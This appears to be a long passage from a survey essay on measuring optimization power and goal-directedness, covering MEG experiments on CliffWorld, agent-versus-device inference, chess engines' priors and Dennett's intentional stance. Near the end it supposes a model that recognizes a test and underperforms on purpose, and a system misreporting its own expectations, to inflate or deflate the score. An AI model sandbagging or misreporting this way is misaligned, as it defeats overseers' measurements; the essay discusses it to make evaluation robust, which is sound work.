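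If the class of utility functions has no restrictions, the problem of the coin string returns. Every deterministic policy has the maximum possible MEG with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. They avoid the problem by defining utility over things other than the agent's actions, such as its position on the board. But if the agent cares about a variable that nobody thought to include, its MEG will be misleadingly low. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, and Vanessa Kosoy's measure of agency does penalise contrived goals.

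### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it an extra square upward. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility version, a small neural network represented the possible utility functions over positions, and the algorithm searched for the one that best predicted the agent's behavior.

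The first experiment varied ε, the rate at which the agent departed from the best move. The results are in nats if they use natural logarithms, as the mouse example does.

| ε | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
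| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four, which made the task easier.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random. But with ε at 0.1, the agent scores 2.4 for the reward it was built to pursue and 26.1 for the utility function that the network found. The known-utility score depends only on average reward, so the low score suggests that occasional wrong moves greatly reduce that average, presumably by sending the agent over the cliff. The network can find a utility function that penalizes those mistakes less.

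The known-utility score also falls from 37.8 to 16.8 as the goal region grows to three squares. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. They describe the decline as general, but the score rises to 18.9 with four squares. The unknown-utility score stays above 32 throughout. Even with four goal squares, the optimal policy heads for the nearest ones, so it looks like the policy of an agent that wants only those squares.

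The unknown-utility algorithm can also get stuck on a utility function that isn't the best, so its result is only a lower bound. If its class of functions includes the real reward, the true score must be at least as high as the known-utility score, but with one goal square the algorithm found 34.3, while the known-utility score was 37.8. The experiments are also small and use only one board. The method requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings of past behaviour aren't enough.

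The result for larger goal regions quantifies an objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025). Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. They found no general way to separate a goal from a more detailed version of it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from behaviour and infinitely many reward functions fit that behaviour.

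Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. They also argue that calculating the score becomes intractable once two mice respond to each other's choices. They are right that the model's level of detail matters, and CliffWorld shows how much. But we can still fairly compare two agents on the same board with the same class of goals, just as the choice of a map didn't prevent us from comparing two drivers.

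### Telling an agent from a device

MEG measures how strongly a system seems to pursue a goal, whereas Orseau and colleagues asked whether to call it an agent at all. They start by giving equal probability to two kinds of explanation for the triangle's path. A device reacts by fixed rules to the square in front of it and to its own last move, with some room for error. An agent wants one of the four balloons, each with probability 1/4, and usually takes a best move toward it. Each explanation gives a probability to the path, and Bayes' rule uses these to calculate how likely the triangle is to be an agent. The path's probability under the agent explanation is the number missing from the optimization power formula, the probability of the behaviour given that an optimizer exists. It already includes the 2-bit penalty for not knowing which balloon the agent wants.

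The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability in nats, so the lower number marks the better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
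| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The run to the magenta balloon favours the agent explanation by 6.85 nats (9.9 bits), or odds of about 940 to 1. The slow walk to the blue balloon is still classed as an agent's, because even a poor route there would be hard to explain without a goal. On the random path, both explanations do slightly worse than assigning each move a probability of 1/4, which would give a log loss of 138.6 nats.

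On another path, the triangle sets off toward one balloon and then turns toward another. Whether it looks like an agent depends on what the observer assumes. An observer who assumes that agents never change goals scores the agent explanation at 92.14 and the device explanation at 64.49, where lower is better, and concludes that the triangle is a device. An observer who allows agents to change goals scores the agent explanation at 30.30 and concludes that the triangle is an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the question is relative to the observer. They also start with a system whose boundary is already clear, so their method doesn't fully supply the agency detector that Demski found missing.

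Later work casts doubt on the distinction itself. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo show that if an observer can choose both the goal and the beliefs to attribute to a system, every system behaves optimally for some choice. That choice may be trivial, such as a goal that nothing the system does can affect. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and environment exactly when it is deterministic. A machine that always prints the same 30 letters therefore has a goal that fully explains it, while a fair coin does not. The theorem makes Yudkowsky's problem with the coin string precise, because it shows that without limits on the possible goals, being fully explained by a goal means only being deterministic. Orseau and colleagues get informative results because they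 allow just four goals and give devices a fair chance to explain the same moves.

### The master key

When the observer does not know the agent's goal, outcomes that are useful for many goals score low. Suppose that an agent has one of eight equally likely goals, and that six of them call for a master key. The observer is certain that the agent will take the key if its goal calls for it and leave it otherwise. If the agent takes the key because its goal calls for it, the tail probability is 6/8 and the score is 0.42 bits. Taking an object that only one of the eight goals calls for would score 3 bits. If all eight goals called for the master key, taking it would score 0.

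The score works badly as an alarm because it falls as more goals make the key worth taking, and a key that opens every door may be just what a guard worries about. But the score is low because the observer expected the agent to take the key, and that expectation is also useful. Without knowing the agent's goal, the observer could have predicted that it would take the key with probability 3/4.

Comparing this baseline with random behaviour recovers that information. Suppose random moves would pick up the master key one time in 1,024, and would pick up the object that only one goal needs equally often. Taking either one then scores 10 bits against random moves. Subtracting the scores for the observer who doesn't know the goal leaves 9.6 bits for the master key and 7 bits for the other object. The difference measures how much more likely an outcome becomes when a capable agent with an unknown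 goal is present, and it is largest for the things that most goals require.

With MEG, by contrast, an observer can detect that the agent is pursuing the key without knowing what the key is for. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect its final goal only through some intermediate variable, the agent is at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the final goal. So if the agent's choices matter only through whether it gets the key, it will look as though it wants the key for its own sake.

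In a real gridworld, taking a key is weaker evidence that the agent needs it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through boards one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. On boards with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model took the key 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs on these boards, compared with 75.5 percent on matching boards without a key.

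An observer who can't see whether there is a door, and thinks it equally likely either way, would use the results of the first two tests to estimate a 0.585 probability that the model takes the key. Seeing the model take the key carries 0.77 bits of surprise and raises the observer's probability of a door from 50 to 85 percent. There remains a 15 percent chance that the model took the key even though there was no door.

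### Stability, non-triviality and safety

When the baseline includes the observer's uncertainty about the goal, the score can change as the observer learns more. If someone tells the observer that the agent wants the magenta balloon, the score for reaching it drops from 2 bits to 0, although the agent made the same moves. Looking inside the agent could have the same effect, since Arghal and colleagues decoded the approximate location of the goal from the language model's internal activity. MEG is more stable because its calculation doesn't use the observer's beliefs once the board and the class of goals are fixed. Learning the real goal may still lead the observer to switch versions of MEG, which can change the score on CliffWorld from 26.1 to 2.4. MacDermott and colleagues add that two otherwise nearly identical policies may get very different scores if a different move at the start sends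 them to different parts of the board.

The first baseline is also close to trivial. It distinguishes an agent that reaches its balloon from one that doesn't, but it gives the same 2 bits to an easy walk and a nearly impossible one. MEG separates careful agents from careless ones, but the results for larger goal regions show that when the goal is unknown, it hardly separates an agent with an easy task from one with a hard task.

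Neither score is reliably relevant to safety. If the baseline includes uncertainty about the goal, a harmless agent with an unusual goal scores higher than one that takes the master key. MEG gives the same score to a system that protects something people value and to one that is equally good at destroying it. This helps an observer who wants to find strong optimizers of either kind, but someone still has to find out which kind each one is.

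Searching for the goal does help with the driver who was secretly heading for a warehouse. If the warehouse is three blocks east and three blocks south, as far away as the airport, a shortest route there scores 5.2 bits against random turns. A passenger who considers only the airport and the warehouse needs 1 bit to identify the destination, which leaves a gain of 4.2 bits. The passenger who was sure of the airport saw no gain. With 64 possible destinations, identifying the right one takes 6 bits, which is more than the 5.2 bits from a single drive.

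## The chess program: the optimizer's own expectations before it deliberates

The passenger and the gridworld observer both watch the optimizer from outside. A remark in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests placing the observer inside it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, did their work once for every game it would play, while the program had to find good moves again in each game. Yudkowsky drew this contrast to explain why people's sense of what is impressive doesn't match the measure, but it also suggests using what the program would have played before it started to search as a baseline.

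A chess program's "expectation" here means the probability it stores or computes for each move before searching, not an expectation in the human sense. Recent programs have such probabilities. *Search-contempt* (2025) recounts that the strongest engines relied on hand-coded chess knowledge until 2017, when AlphaZero learned the game by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Generating those games costs millions of dollars in computation, but training is done only once. It produces a neural network that gives every legal move a probability, and a search then improves on those probabilities in each position.

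### How a program can be uncertain about its own move

Before it searches, the program already has its own code, the position and the rules, which together determine its move. It lacks only the result of the computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this kind of uncertainty with a computer whose algorithm we know. We may be unsure of its output because we haven't seen the input, which might depend on a coin toss. We may also be unsure because we haven't worked out what the algorithm does, which might be to report whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking can resolve our uncertainty about the digit, which is called logical uncertainty, but not our uncertainty about the coin toss.

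Standard probability theory doesn't allow a reasoner to be uncertain about the result of a calculation it hasn't yet done. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Such a reasoner would also know which move its search was going to choose, so every choice would score 0 bits. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to at least 1950, in the work of the statistician I. J. Good. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through calculation alone.

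Logical induction is a way to assign such probabilities. Each day, the algorithm gives every statement in a formal language a price, as though the statement were a share that pays one dollar if true. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 percent. Roughly, the prices must not let any trader with a quickly computable strategy make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Prices that meet this condition have many sensible properties. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digit.

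The statement "This program, run on this position, plays the queen sacrifice" is about a computation, so a logical inductor can give it a probability of 10% on one day and 80% on a later one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This supports using the earlier probabilities to score the later choice, since the reasoner itself treats the change as an improvement.

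*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes logical induction as the crown jewel of the field, but the algorithm wouldn't help a chess program playing under a time limit. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it wastes resources, doesn't select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. Their result shows that a program can assign reasonable probabilities to the results of its own unfinished computation, but we have to examine a real program to find out what probabilities it assigns.

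### Expecting a move and expecting a win

Before it deliberates, a chess program can have expectations about its next move or about the result of the game, and the two give different baselines. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the difference with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You therefore make the same predictions about each player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it saw something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

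Arbital adds that an agent faces a similar problem with its own later choices when it considers what another minute of thought will bring. A strong chess program with accurate beliefs about itself would expect to win without knowing how. If that expectation is the baseline, winning shows almost no optimization power, just as arriving did when the passenger trusted the driver. The useful baseline is a RandomBlue made from the program's own probabilities, which plays each move as the program would without searching.

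### The cost of deliberation

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) builds a theory from the same starting point. In this theory, a decision changes a prior behaviour into a final one, and the change has a cost. Ortega and Braun assume that the cost depends only on how probable the new state was given the old one, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable changes cost more. Only a multiple of −log p meets all three conditions, so the cost of reaching a state has the same form as Yudkowsky's score.

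Let Q(x) be the probability of move x before deliberation and P(x) its probability afterwards. The agent chooses P to maximize

Σₓ P(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σₓ P(x) log ( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, which measures how far deliberation has moved the probabilities, and 1/β is the price of moving them. The solution is

P(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z,

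where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. MacDermott and colleagues used the same form for their model mouse, with random guesses as the prior. Here the prior can already favour some moves, and at β = 0 the agent simply acts on it.

Suppose a program gives three moves prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It searches, and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. It then plays the third move, which is the best one. The divergence is

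0.1 log₂(0.1/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.1) = 2.02 bits.

Yudkowsky's formula gives −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits, because the prior probability of a move at least this good was 0.1.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple search model that helps explain the gap. An agent draws options at random from its prior until one lands in a target set. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. The third move takes ten draws on average, and log₂ 10 is 3.32. So on this baseline, optimization power is the logarithm of the average number of draws the program would need to find something as good without deliberating.

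A program that only has to end with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 needs fewer guesses. It can draw from the prior, accept the third move every time, the second one time in 16 and the first one time in 56, and draw again after each rejection. This reproduces the final probabilities exactly and takes eight draws on average, or 3 bits. Requiring the best move adds the other 0.32 bits, which is the surprise when a move with probability 0.8 occurs.

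The eight draws amount to 0.98 bits more than the divergence. Ortega and colleagues show that the total bits required by the search equal the divergence plus the average required to accept a move once the agent has drawn it. Acceptance takes 0 bits for the third move, 4 for the second and 5.8 for the first, which average 0.98 when weighted by the final probabilities. If the search had ended with complete certainty in the third move, all three figures would be 3.32 bits.

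The divergence also doesn't depend on which moves are good, only on how much the program's expectations changed. If a bug in the evaluation had led the program to favour the third move when it was really the worst, the divergence would still be 2.02 bits. But the move would score 0 on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which compares how good the chosen move is with the program's initial expectations.

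Neither number measures computing time, since an hour's search that leaves the probabilities unchanged has a divergence of zero. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) uses the divergence as a proxy for any resource, on the grounds that resource use must grow with the information processed. That is plausible for the minimum resources needed to change the probabilities, but a real search can use far more. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats the divergence as one of several possible cost functions, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) leaves its relation to computing time and memory for future work.

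### AlphaZero and Leela without their search

The prior is easy to find in AlphaZero. *MCTS as regularized policy optimization* (2020) explains that the program's search starts from a policy network's move probabilities and computes improved ones. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations, exploring further along moves to which the network gives high probability or that have turned out well so far. The network also outputs a value, which estimates who is winning in each position the search reaches.

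In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same design, each with and without search. Each pair of players met 400 times. With 400 search simulations, AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 to 2470, and Leela's rose from 2292 to 2858. Search also raised the share of chess puzzles solved from 56.1 to 95.6 percent for AlphaZero and from 88.6 to 99.6 percent for Leela.

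We can convert these playing strengths roughly into bits. The standard rating formula gives a player rated d points below an opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). Ignoring draws, the table shows how surprising a win against an opponent rated 2470 would be if the program had played without its search. It also includes two other baselines, the full program and the value network, which rates the position after each legal move.

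| Baseline | AlphaZero's chance of winning | Score for a win | Leela's chance of winning | Score for a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 1.8% | 5.8 bits | 26% | 1.9 bits |
| Value network alone | 6.0% | 4.1 bits | 43% | 1.2 bits |
| Full program with search | 50% | 1.0 bit | 90% | 0.15 bits |

Measured relative to its own policy network, AlphaZero scores three times as many bits as Leela for beating the same opponent. Leela with search wins more often, but AlphaZero still averages 2.9 bits a game to Leela's 1.7, counting losses as 0. Leela is the better player but scores lower because its network is stronger without search.

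The exact figures deserve little weight, since draws are common in strong chess. Ruoss and colleagues also warn that comparisons between engines have many caveats, such as differences in training. But the two policy networks are 515 rating points apart, and the margins of error are 25 points or less.

### Skill that moves into the prior

This reversal is a serious objection to the baseline because training is designed to produce it. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, about rebuilding AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, explains that the search suggests a better move than the network would have made, and that move becomes a target for training the network. Suppose that after training, the program from the earlier example gives the third move a probability of 0.8 before searching. Playing it then scores 0.32 bits, down from 3.32, although the program makes the same move in the same position.

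*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compares AlphaZero with a modified version called VISA-VIS. Both reach optimal performance when they search, but VISA-VIS learns a much stronger policy network. If each program's optimization power were measured against its own policy network, VISA-VIS would score lower even though it plays equally well.

A chess program can be strong without searching at all. Ruoss and colleagues trained a neural network on 15 billion move evaluations by the engine Stockfish, which a single copy of Stockfish would take about 8,864 days to produce. The network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. If we don't count those estimates as deliberation, the network's choice is the same before and after deliberating, so each move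 scores 0 bits, apart from any surprise left in its own random choices.

How far can the fall go? *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (2018) gives the best prior for an agent that faces many situations: the average of its final probabilities across them. Imagine many positions that all get the same prior of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a search that always settles on the best move. If the prior is accurate, the first move turns out best in 70 percent of those positions, the second in 20 percent and the third in 10 percent. The average score is then the entropy of the prior,

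−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits.

With 30 equally likely moves, the average would be 4.9 bits. The limit of 1.44 bits for calibrated observers doesn't apply because it assumes the observer knows the preference ordering in advance, and the program has to search to find the best move. But the average falls as the network improves and assigns a higher probability to the final choice, and it would be zero if the network always predicted that choice with certainty.

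*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* found that AlphaZero played considerably worse without search, and suggests that the search is partly responsible for this gap. The network only has to be good enough for the search to work well, so it never learns an optimal policy of its own.

Defenders of this baseline can reply that it measures what deliberation adds, and that training should be counted separately. Against a random choice among the three moves, playing the best one is worth log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The untrained program's prior of 0.1 for that move was worse than random, so it started 1.74 bits behind and the search made up 3.32. After training, the network supplies 1.26 bits and the search 0.32. The total is 1.58 bits in both cases, and the split shows how much of the skill now lies in the network and how much in the search. This is a good reply, but it takes the total from the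 random baseline and uses the program's own expectations only to divide that total between training and search.

### When deliberation begins

Even that division depends on when deliberation starts, and nothing in the program marks that point. Moving the start from the policy network to the value network lowers AlphaZero's score for a win from 5.8 bits to 4.1. The policy network isn't a natural starting point either, because in a program like Leela the prior is already the result of some planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) finds that Leela's network has learned to look ahead internally, before any search begins. A bot that plays from a smaller Leela policy network alone has achieved blitz and rapid ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

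Going back further raises another difficulty, because the program has to compute something to have any expectation at all. Ortega and colleagues describe a related regress, in which an agent that reasons about the resources its reasoning uses must spend more resources doing so, and would have to reason about those in turn. They avoid the regress with an agent that doesn't have to weigh its use of resources. It pursues its goal until it unexpectedly runs out of them, and its choice looks like a trade-off between utility and resource use only to an outside observer. This explains how deliberation can end, but not when it begins. The theory takes the prior as an input, so whoever applies the theory has to choose the starting point.

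The strongest point in this baseline's favor is that scores measured from different starting points fit together. If the probability of the best move rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first second and to 0.8 in the next, the first second accounts for 2 bits, the next for 1, and the final choice for the remaining 0.32. Two people who start the clock a second apart will report different scores for the move, but they can agree on the whole sequence. This works because optimization power is measured in logarithms that add across stages, which the divergences of successive stages generally don't do.

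A fixed allowance of computing time is a reasonable convention for the baseline. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, plots playing strength, relative to a conventional engine given 40 milliseconds a move, against thinking time. One could score a program against its own play at 40 milliseconds a move. Others could reproduce the result, though a faster computer would fit more deliberation into the baseline.

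### Optimizers without beliefs, and beliefs that mislead

Natural selection has no expectations to use as a baseline. But the prior in Ortega and Braun's theory can describe behaviour without describing belief, which suggests using the frequencies of gene variants in a population instead. Suppose selection changes the frequencies of three variants from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The divergence is again 2.02 bits. The mathematics is similar too, because selection multiplies each frequency by the variant's relative fitness and rescales the results, much as deliberation multiplies each prior probability by exp(βU).

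The substitute makes a biologist the observer, because a population doesn't expect anything. The biologist has to measure the frequencies and decide which generation counts as the start. A thermostat may have nothing to measure, since it has no collection of variants and no earlier inclination to revise. This baseline then gives it no score, even though it steers the temperature.

A system that can state its expectations may state them falsely. A program that would have chosen the third move 10 percent of the time might report a probability of 80 percent, so its score for choosing that move would be 0.32 bits instead of 3.32. It might misreport because it models itself poorly, or because it gains by appearing to have deliberated little. A reported probability of zero would make the score infinite. Logical inductors learn accurate beliefs about their own beliefs and avoid extreme probabilities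 like zero for anything not yet proven or disproven, but ordinary programs aren't guaranteed to do either.

It is safer to observe what the system does when it can't deliberate. With AlphaZero, we can read the probabilities from the policy network. With a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, we could ask the same question 100 times with the reasoning switched off. If 10 answers are correct, a correct answer after reasoning scores 3.32 bits, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

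Behaviour can also mislead. A model that recognized the test could answer badly on purpose when its reasoning was turned off, which would inflate the score by making the reasoning seem to achieve more than it did. Comparing results across several limits on thinking time would make this deception harder, though still possible, because the model would have to fake a consistent pattern of improvement.

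### Results on the three tests

The score doesn't change when outsiders learn more. An engineer who reads the whole program and can predict its move still measures 3.32 bits, because the baseline is the program's own expectations. This answers Baker's worry that an algorithm stops optimizing once somebody understands it. But the score can change when the program itself learns. If it stores the result of its search and meets the same position again, it gives the third move a probability near 1 and scores close to 0 for playing it. If the stored result makes it a different system, then a learning program becomes a different system after almost every game.

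This measure is **non-trivial** within a single program. With the network and the starting point fixed, a search that finds better moves scores higher on average. The measure can fail badly when comparing programs, as AlphaZero and Leela show. The network trained on Stockfish's evaluations scores almost no bits, even though it plays at grandmaster level.

**Safety relevance** is weakest when training has contributed the most to a program's behavior. The score is near 0 both for a program that has learned to cause harm without deliberating and for one that has learned to do nothing of interest. The score is more useful for testing. If engineers judge a program by its quick answers and its users then let it think for an hour, a high score means the quick answers were a poor guide to what it would do. In the tournament, someone who had seen only AlphaZero's policy network would have expected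 it to beat an opponent rated 2470 about once in 55 games, but with 400 simulations a move it would win about half.

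## Solved checkers: a human analyst as the observer

The observer can also be a human analyst, such as the person who judged AlphaZero by its policy network alone. The analyst can use as a baseline either what they would have done in the program's place or what they expect the program to do. Unlike the program's own prior, this baseline changes whenever the analyst learns something.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post about the measure raised checkers as an awkward case. Yudkowsky had said that a problem that stumps one mind may be easy for another, and that a far superior mind might find chess pointless because a simple program like Deep Blue can solve it. The commenter replied that a program could now play provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's argument implied that playing checkers no longer required any optimization power, since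 the program solves it as deterministically as water runs downhill.

Others in the thread rejected that conclusion. One said it would be odd to call something an optimization problem only while we lack the solution. Another called the checkers program the most powerful optimizer possible for its domain and thought it irrelevant that the program is deterministic or provably correct.

An invented position shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose the program has eight legal moves and plays the only one that keeps the best result it can guarantee. Each analyst below uses their own chance of finding that move as the baseline. The last column is for a game with 20 such positions, assuming the analyst's chances in them are independent.

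| Analyst | Chance of finding the move | Score for the move | Score for 20 such moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who usually falls for a trap | 1/20 | 4.3 bits | 86 bits |
| Someone who picks legal moves at random | 1/8 | 3 bits | 60 bits |
| Good club player | 1/2 | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| Owner of the full solution | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The commenter's conclusion is correct for the analyst in the last row, who could play as well as the program. But the score measures how far the program is ahead of the analyst, so it doesn't show that the program is doing nothing. The score is higher for the beginner than for the random player because the beginner plays worse than chance in this position.

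### What impresses a human

Yudkowsky treated this kind of score as a separate quantity called impressiveness. People take a base level of intelligence for granted and measure only how improbable it is to do better, so a solution that seems obvious to them counts for little even if a chimpanzee could hardly ever find it. He thought this explained why many people said that AI had made no progress. If a program's answer beats 99.9 percent of random attempts, it scores 10 bits against random noise, but if 98 percent of adults would do at least as well without trying, it scores only 0.03 bits against them, and they think the program is stupid.

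The two measures can rank tasks in opposite orders. Another commenter compared two programs that each output 10 million bits. One must make every bit the same as the bit before it, while the other must produce an audio file of a nice song. Only two strings satisfy the first requirement, so meeting it scores 9,999,999 bits against random output. Far more strings encode a nice song, so producing one scores lower. But the commenter thought the song was obviously harder, since a few lines of code can output all ones or all zeros.

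Yudkowsky answered that the commenter had written those few lines mentally, without noticing any effort. A mind that couldn't see the rule might have to work hard on each bit, yet find it easy to sing audio files. For a human analyst who sees the rule at once, the string of identical bits scores 0 bits. If the analyst would write an equally good song once in 1,000 attempts, the song scores about 10 bits.

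He concluded that impressiveness should be defined in terms of optimization power, because impressiveness depends on many facts about how humans search for answers. That is a good reason not to use a human analyst as the standard for every optimizer. The analyst's score can still be useful, since people who oversee AI systems may need to know how far a system can go beyond what they would think of.

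### Agency that disappears on inspection

Demski described Vingean agency in 2022. The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict an agent smarter than oneself. In Demski's account, the observer, Bob, believes that the agent, Alice, knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her actions to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can't work out what she will do, so he predicts her by asking what would be good or bad for her goals.

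Bob has little reason to track Alice's beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he concludes that there is probably cheese to the left.

Demski described a spectrum, with Alice ahead of Bob in everything at one end and Alice so simple that Bob can predict her completely at the other. As Bob learns more, or gets better at working out the consequences of what he knows, he moves toward the second end and Alice's Vingean agency vanishes. The checkers program goes from the first end to the second when an analyst reads the solution. Beforehand, the analyst can't predict the program's moves but is sure it won't make a mistake. Afterwards, the analyst can predict the moves too, although the program hasn't changed.

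One reader didn't see why this was a problem. He or she argued that we can explain why a helium balloon rises by the density of gases or, in principle, by calculating the motion of every molecule, and that the second explanation doesn't discredit the idea of density. Demski replied that he was trying to explain a gap in the theory. The standard theorems about rational choice assume that we can predict all of an agent's decisions, including ones it will never face, and then assign it beliefs and preferences that fit. Demski thought this view leaves out the uncertainty that connects agency to optimization, and that this makes agency hard to understand, just as entropy would be hard to understand without uncertainty.

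The reader is right that a concept can remain valid when someone no longer needs it, but that isn't enough for a measurement. If two analysts study two checkers programs and only one has read the solution, their scores will depend as much on what each analyst knows as on the programs.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

Philosophers had already argued about whether agency depends on the observer's limits. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways to predict a system. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably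 predicts its behaviour.

This seems to let in too much. Dennett's example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. We could say it believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew it wouldn't move, so the beliefs and desires gave us no new power to predict.

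But an analyst who has memorized perfect checkers play cannot predict the program any better by supposing that it wants to win. From that analyst's point of view, does the program then want anything more than a lectern does? Dennett discussed a broader version of this problem, which he credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians can predict everything humans do by tracking subatomic particles. They know days ahead what ink marks will record the closing level of the stock market, without needing to think of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. If having beliefs depends on the observer's need for the intentional stance, then humans have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

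Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a pattern that exists whether or not they care about it. They might watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, without seeing that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

He also imagined a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. They watch a woman answer the telephone and hear her tell her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a huge number of details, including the braking at one intersection that prevents a crash. A Martian without the intentional stance would be baffled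 that the human could predict this without those calculations.

A later essay, Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), makes "real" more precise. It uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which take 900 bits to send dot by dot. A pattern exists in the data if some description of the data takes fewer than 900 bits, whether or not anyone can come up with it. Observers still differ in what they notice. Expert chess players can memorize a position from a real game at a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are in random positions.

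We can put a rough number on one of these patterns. Dennett remarks in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90 percent of the legal moves in chess. If the opponent always chooses from the other 10 percent, and those moves are equally likely, using the stance saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per move. The Martian can do this calculation as well as a human. The saving is close to what MacDermott and colleagues measure with MEG, which is the gain in prediction over random guessing.

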